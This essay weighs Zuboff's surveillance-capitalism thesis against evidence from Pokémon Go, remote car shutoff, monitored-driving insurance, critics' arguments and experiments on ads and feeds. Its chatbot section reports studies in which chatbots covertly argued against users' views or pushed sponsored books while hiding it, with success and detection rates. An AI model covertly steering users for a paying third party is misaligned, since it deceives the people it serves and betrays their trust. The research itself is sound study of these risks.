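Niantic seems to have earned most of its income from players rather than sponsors. John Hanke, the company's founder, told Forbes in 2016 that in-game purchases "will be the majority of the revenue," as quoted by Game Developer. PYMNTS calculates that sponsorships could have brought in $75 million at 15 cents a visit, or $250 million at 50 cents, which was above the real price. Players spent $635.4 million in 2017, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Pokémon Go catches nearly $8 billion in eight years*. If the sponsorship estimates covered the same year, sponsors would have supplied between 11% and 28% of the total.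 These shares are rough, because the periods may not match and app stores keep part of what players spend. Still, they make it hard to accept that the sponsors were the "actual customers" and the game was mainly a way to deliver people to them.

Pokémon Go has lasted well beyond its initial craze. In 2025 Niantic sold its games business to the mobile games company Scopely for $3.5 billion (Steinbach, 2025, *The Niantic Web Store*). Players spent an estimated $141.5 million on the game in July 2026, the month of its tenth anniversary (PocketGamer.biz, 2026, *Pokémon Go revenue rockets to a four-year high of $141.5m*). But Niantic's program for small sponsors stopped taking new applications, which would be surprising if the program could deliver customers almost without fail.

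Niantic kept its mapping technology and moved it into a new company, Niantic Spatial, which Hanke leads. The company trains AI models of physical places partly on scans that players made by filming PokéStops and other landmarks with their phones. Scanning was optional, and Niantic gave in-game rewards for some of it. This use of the scans supports Zuboff's point about hidden purposes better than the sponsored stops do. She expected the game to supply data for improving maps, and a player who filmed a statue for a few virtual items might easily not have known that the video would help train a commercial AI model. But the scans record what places look like, and using them to build maps is quite different from predicting or controlling what players do.

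### Switching off a car

Zuboff's clearest example of herding is the car that won't start because its owner has missed a payment. Google's Hal Varian had said that it was now "a lot easier" for a lender to have a monitoring system disable the car and report where to collect it. The vehicle-tracking company Spireon sold lenders a system that warned drivers who fell behind, disabled the car once the payment was late enough, and located it for repossession.

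A lender can phone a driver who is behind on her car payments and explain why paying now would be wise, which is persuasion. It can offer to drop the late fee if she pays by Friday, which is an open incentive. Or it can disable the engine, which is force. Persuasion and incentives work only if the driver responds to them, whereas a disabled engine keeps the car parked whatever she thinks or wants.

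That is why remote shutoff comes so close to guaranteeing an outcome, and also why it is such weak evidence about subtle influence. A locked door keeps nearly everyone out of a room, but that doesn't show that signs and advertisements can do the same. Even with remote shutoff, the lender can guarantee only that the car stays where it is, not that a driver who has no money will pay.

Zuboff's best argument about shutoff is a serious objection to giving lenders that power. She calls shutoff the "uncontract" because an automatic procedure replaces the promises, discussion and trust that people use to deal with a broken agreement. She asks what happens if there is a child in the car, or a blizzard. A person at the lender could hear the explanation and wait a day, but a system that acts only on the payment record would not.

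### Insurance priced by monitored driving

Car insurance offers a better test of conditioning, because some insurers reward customers for driving in a particular way and measure whether they do. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, studied one such program at a large US insurer, using data on 135,540 people in 15 states who had asked for a quote. About 30% joined. A device they plugged into the car beeped whenever they braked hard, and they could check their driving each day in an app. They got a small discount for joining, a revised one after 75 days, and a permanent one after at most 26 weeks. The permanent discount averaged 12% and could reach 25%, and the insurer never raised anyone's price for driving badly.

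Drivers braked hard an average of about 5.5 times a day in the first week and fewer than three times a day in the last. Part of that drop came from people leaving the program, some of whom had often braked hard. To account for this, the researchers followed the same drivers over time and estimated that hard braking fell by 21% over six months. They found no significant change in how far people drove, which makes sense because braking more gently takes very little effort, while most people can't easily shorten the trip to work.

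The researchers tested whether the beeps alone explained the improvement or the discount also contributed. They compared states with higher and lower premiums, because a percentage discount is worth more where insurance is expensive. Drivers in states with higher premiums improved more, although they had received the same kind of feedback. The states may differ in other ways, but this suggests that the money mattered too.

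The 21% figure still doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. The insurer had no record of how people drove before they joined, so the study missed any improvement that came as soon as they plugged in the device. It also had no comparison group of similar drivers without the device, who might also have changed over six months. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, the version published in 2019, describes a "relationship" between monitoring and driving, where the 2017 abstract had claimed an "effect." The data also stop when the device is removed, so they don't show whether drivers stayed careful once they had a permanent discount and no longer earned anything by braking gently.

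Most important, the drivers chose to take part. About 70% of customers declined the offer, and about 35% of those who joined left before the six months ended. People who expect to do well, or who want to drive better, are more likely to join and stay, so the insurer could not expect everyone else to improve as much.

Zuboff writes that drivers are unaware of most of what happens in monitored insurance. In this program, the insurer kept the scoring formula secret, but the influence itself was hardly hidden, since a beep works only if the driver hears it. The harsher measures she describes, such as instant price rises and curfews, come largely from patents and consultants' reports, which show what companies might like to do.

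Her worry about consent is more convincing when applied to the future. The consulting firm Deloitte found that most consumers rejected this kind of monitoring, and it advised insurers to win them over with large enough savings or by making the monitoring "fun." If that failed, insurers could stress that surveillance was "part of the world we live in now." An optional discount leaves people free to refuse as long as ordinary insurance stays affordable. But if most careful drivers accept monitoring, insurers may treat everyone else as a bad risk and charge them more, perhaps more than many can afford.

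## Do these methods amount to mass behavioral control?

Zuboff's best-known critics share her alarm about technology companies but think she misunderstands where the companies' power comes from. None of these critics measured how well companies can change behavior, so their arguments need checking against experiments on advertising, social media feeds and chatbots.

### Mind control or monopoly

The novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow wrote a book-length reply to Zuboff, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He criticizes her for believing what the companies tell advertisers while distrusting everything else they say. A company that sells persuasion has a strong incentive to exaggerate how persuasive it is. Large advertising sales don't prove that the persuasion works either, since advertisers may be deluded or have nowhere else to advertise.

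Doctorow thinks most supposed mind control is ordinary ad targeting, fraud, or the effect of market dominance. A diaper company that advertises to people who read about babies is reaching people who are already likely to need diapers. A lender that pitches a bad loan to desperate people is committing fraud. Google handles more than 86% of web searches, by his figure, so a bad ranking can misinform many people even if Google has no special skill at persuasion.

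Doctorow accepts that some techniques, such as countdown timers on checkout pages, get around people's judgment, but he thinks most people soon get used to them. His example is FarmVille, the Facebook game that seemed to have hooked everyone around 2009. By 2013 its maker, Zynga, had lost half its users. A small minority never adapts, as with slot machines, and Doctorow calls their vulnerability "a real concern" but not a threat to society as a whole.

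Doctorow's point about sales talk seriously weakens the evidence from Zuboff's anonymous interviews. It doesn't apply to the Facebook experiments, which had control groups. He also offers little evidence for his own claim that campaigns to replace true beliefs with false ones have a "small and temporary" effect. His search example is closer to Zuboff's account than he admits, because a company that narrows people's options by deciding which answers they see is doing something much like herding.

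Monopoly explains why people can't easily leave Google or Facebook, but not why a drugstore chain with plenty of rivals tries to steer its customers too. Zuboff doubts that breaking up the giants would help much, since it might replace two surveillance capitalists with ten. The security expert Bruce Schneier took a middle position in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), where he wrote, "I think it's both." His post is too short to argue for this position, but the position is easy to defend. A company without serious rivals can collect more data because its users have nowhere to go, and that data makes it harder for a rival to catch up.

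Doctorow still puts monopoly first. *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) describes a Harvard event in the fall of 2026 where he talked about platforms that people have grown to hate but struggle to leave. This kind of power doesn't require persuasion, because users who are stuck will put up with a worse service whatever they think of it.

### What the companies are after

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, argues in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019) that Zuboff's book contains a modest thesis, that Google and Facebook gather data at their users' expense, and an ambitious one, that surveillance capitalism now dominates the economy and its imperatives override those of ordinary capitalism. In his view, she asserts the ambitious thesis without testing it and fills the gaps with the circular argument that surveillance capitalists behave as they do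 because surveillance capitalism demands it.

Morozov argues that the companies are driven by long-term profit rather than by behavior modification, though he does not say that behavior modification fails. They seek that profit by outgrowing competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political influence. Collecting data and changing behavior are also means to that end, and they matter more in online advertising than elsewhere. Uber, for example, lost billions of dollars a year trying to beat its rivals, which a desire for data doesn't explain very well. Morozov also thinks "surveillance capitalism" is the wrong name, because both the capitalism Zuboff fears and the kinder version she hopes for collect people's data. He thinks her real objection is to the manipulation that follows.

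Zuboff could grant that profit comes first, because her prediction imperative already describes how companies compete for profit in one kind of market. Morozov's theory covers more companies but explains less about each, since saying that firms shape behavior when it is profitable doesn't specify when it is profitable. His criticism is stronger against her claim that behavior modification now governs the whole economy, but it doesn't address how well the methods work.

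Rob Lucas comes closer to the question of mass behavioral control in *The Surveillance Business* (New Left Review, 2020). He thinks Zuboff is strongest when she connects technological power with behaviorist psychology, and weakest on economics. He argues that advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it, so Google and Facebook depend on profits made in other industries, which limits how far they can drive capitalism as a whole.

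Lucas also argues that certainty about what people will buy would reduce demand for advertising. If a platform could guarantee that a shopper would spend her last $50 on one company's shoes, other advertisers would have no reason to pay to reach her. He concludes that it makes more sense for platforms to predict behavior just well enough for several advertisers to keep pursuing the same customers.

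But a platform could auction the guaranteed $50 sale to the highest bidder, which might earn more than selling several companies a chance at it. So a platform might still want to sell a guarantee, even though limited incomes mean that not every advertiser can have one.

Reviewing Zuboff's book, Breckenridge (2020) called its claims about the overthrow of democracy and capitalism "colossal" and thought they "probably cannot be demonstrated." That may be true of the theory as a whole, but researchers can test whether particular methods change what people buy, think or do.

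### Advertising

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ads work better when they suit the viewer's personality. In one experiment, the researchers used Facebook "likes" to find probable extraverts and introverts, then showed them ads for a beauty retailer written for one type or the other. People who saw an ad matched to their personality were about 50% more likely to buy something than those who saw a mismatched one.

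The campaign reached about 3.1 million people but led to only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Doctorow notes that tripling such a low rate can still leave it below 1%.

Even the 50% figure is disputed. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that Facebook doesn't show ads to a random part of an audience. Its system looks for the people most likely to respond to each ad, so the matched and mismatched ads may have reached different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but it is hard to be sure without random assignment.

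*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by assigning people at random. It studied an $8.9 million program of social media ads against Donald Trump in the 2020 election. The ads ran for eight months in five closely contested states and had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump, though the fall could easily have been chance. The researchers had no record of how people voted, so the ads may have changed some votes without changing turnout. Still, the turnout changes in the two groups after eight months of advertising were about as large as the effect of Facebook's one-day banner in 2010.

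Zuboff expects more intimate data to make influence more effective. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea with AI-written political messages. The messages changed people's attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that tailoring them to the individual worked much better than sending everyone the same message. Personal data may still help a company decide whom to approach, which is the segmenting that Doctorow describes.

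### Feed ranking

Ads are a small part of what people see on a social network, whereas the ranking system sets the order of nearly everything. During the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test the effect of ranking, and published the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* In a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, they switched randomly chosen users from the usual ranking to a feed with the newest posts first for three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarization did not change detectably.

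This supports one part of Zuboff's account, because the ranking clearly kept people on the site for longer. It counts against the idea that the ranking strongly influenced their politics. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had taken emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. The comparison may therefore have made the usual algorithm look less harmful than it was at other times.

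Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms changed how warmly they felt toward the other party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

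Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X used in 2023 by randomly assigning almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on shifted some opinions to the right. For example, they became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. Their party loyalty did not change significantly.

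Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to. This may be why the Meta study found so little, since it only tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm they have used for years.

An effect of 5 points on political priorities is large enough to worry about in a system that reaches so many people. But it doesn't show that X was trying to change anyone's politics, since a system that promotes whatever keeps people reading could move opinion as a side effect. Zuboff, by contrast, mostly argues from companies' intentions to their results.

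### Chatbots and awareness

Chatbots are the most persuasive technology tested so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a separate test, the AI was also nearly three times as effective at raising real donations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models also outperform standard campaign ads.

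In such studies, people have a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the hidden influence Zuboff describes. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

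Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The standardized effects were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

Zuboff holds that companies' influence depends on escaping awareness, and Lucas describes her as treating users' consciousness as a threat to revenue. But the covert chatbot did far worse than the open one, which suggests that hiding the attempt isn't the main source of its power. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the open conversation was entirely about an economic policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, which probably doesn't happen often. The covert chatbot may have done worse because its arguments were hidden or because it made too few of them.

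A test of political opinion also doesn't show how well a chatbot can steer shoppers. People often already have a view on economic policy, and this chatbot argued against it. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a novel has no position to defend and wants to be told what to choose. The chatbot also needs to steer her only once, for long enough to make the sale.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the percentage of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion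 scored zero.

| How people encountered sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to push them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to push them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

These are by far the largest effects in any of the experiments here, and they give little reason to hope that labels will protect shoppers. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could have been chance. Hiding the attempt made the chatbot harder to detect but reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 points, presumably because a chatbot that must be subtle can't push as hard. Zuboff is right that most people didn't notice the steering, but it worked nearly as well on people who had been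 told to expect it.

Understanding how a chatbot might influence you may help more than just knowing that a book is sponsored. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gives people some protection, which fits Zuboff's view better.

Getting 61% of people to choose a sponsored book would be valuable to a bookseller, but it is limited evidence of behavioral control. The chatbot could recommend any of the sponsored books, which made up a fifth of the catalog, so it could look for one that suited the reader. Getting most people to take one particular book would be much harder. The stakes were also low. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, most people in every group took the dollar, and the chatbot's persuasion made no significant difference to how many kept the book. It changed which book people chose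 without making them want a book more, which fits Lucas's account of companies competing for the same limited spending.

Neither chatbot experiment tested habits, which depend more on repeated rewards than on argument. Pokémon Go and monitored driving provide better evidence about habits.

Chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of comparable effects in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can use the technology. This may be partly because few people choose to spend ten minutes being argued with. Velez and colleagues similarly note that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Shopping is different because the customer starts the conversation.

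### What the companies don't publish

Zuboff's defenders can reply that outsiders are judging the companies on little evidence. Google and Facebook constantly run experiments and keep nearly all the results private. Salvi and colleagues note that it is difficult to audit a conversational system without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. According to Doctorow, Google even argues that its search results are too important for it to reveal how it ranks them, because someone might exploit the information. Academic experiments are also short, and a company that had refined its methods for years might get much better results than a few researchers with a browser extension.

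The secrecy of companies' results is a good reason to be uncertain, and a very good reason to give independent researchers access to the data, but it isn't evidence that the hidden effects are large. The unpublished results could just as well be mostly failures, since most product tests fail. A company might want to hide a powerful technique from regulators, but it would also want to boast about it to advertisers.

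Some effects are also harder to keep secret than others. If Facebook could make most people buy a product on demand, advertisers would soon find out from their own randomized tests, and so would everyone else. Nobody has the same reason to measure what years of using a feed do to people's habits, moods or political views, so large effects of that kind could stay hidden for much longer, perhaps even from the company. The argument from secret data is therefore a fairly weak defense of "guaranteed outcomes" in advertising, but a stronger warning about side effects that no customer is paying for.

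### When manipulation fails

Another defense of Zuboff is that secretly trying to steer people for someone else's benefit wrongs them even if the attempt fails. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which novel she would enjoy, and it pushes one because a publisher has paid for the recommendation. Even if she picks a different book, the company has wronged her by secretly serving the publisher when she asked for advice in her own interest. Similarly, a doctor who takes a kickback to recommend a drug has betrayed the patient even if the patient never fills the prescription.

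Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them and so denies them that chance. By this standard, an open conversation may be acceptable even if it changes many minds. But if a commercial chatbot did for a paying client what the chatbot of Velez and colleagues did in their experiment, its users could fairly object to eight weeks of deception, however little their opinions changed.

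How much this matters still depends partly on the results. A company that tricks a million people into taking out bad loans does far more harm than one that tries and fails, and regulators with limited time should probably start with the first. The stakes and the target also matter. Advertising a beauty product to a girl because she has just deleted a selfie would be exploitative whether or not she buys it, while hidden promotion of a free e-book is a much smaller offense.

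The argument applies better to tuning than to conditioning, since the monitored drivers and the Pokémon Go players mostly knew which behavior earned the rewards. It also supports Zuboff's moral complaint better than her description of the companies' power. The woman who turned down the sponsored novel was manipulated and has every right to be angry, but she made up her own mind, which is hard to reconcile with Zuboff's claim that hidden influence leaves no room for self-determination.
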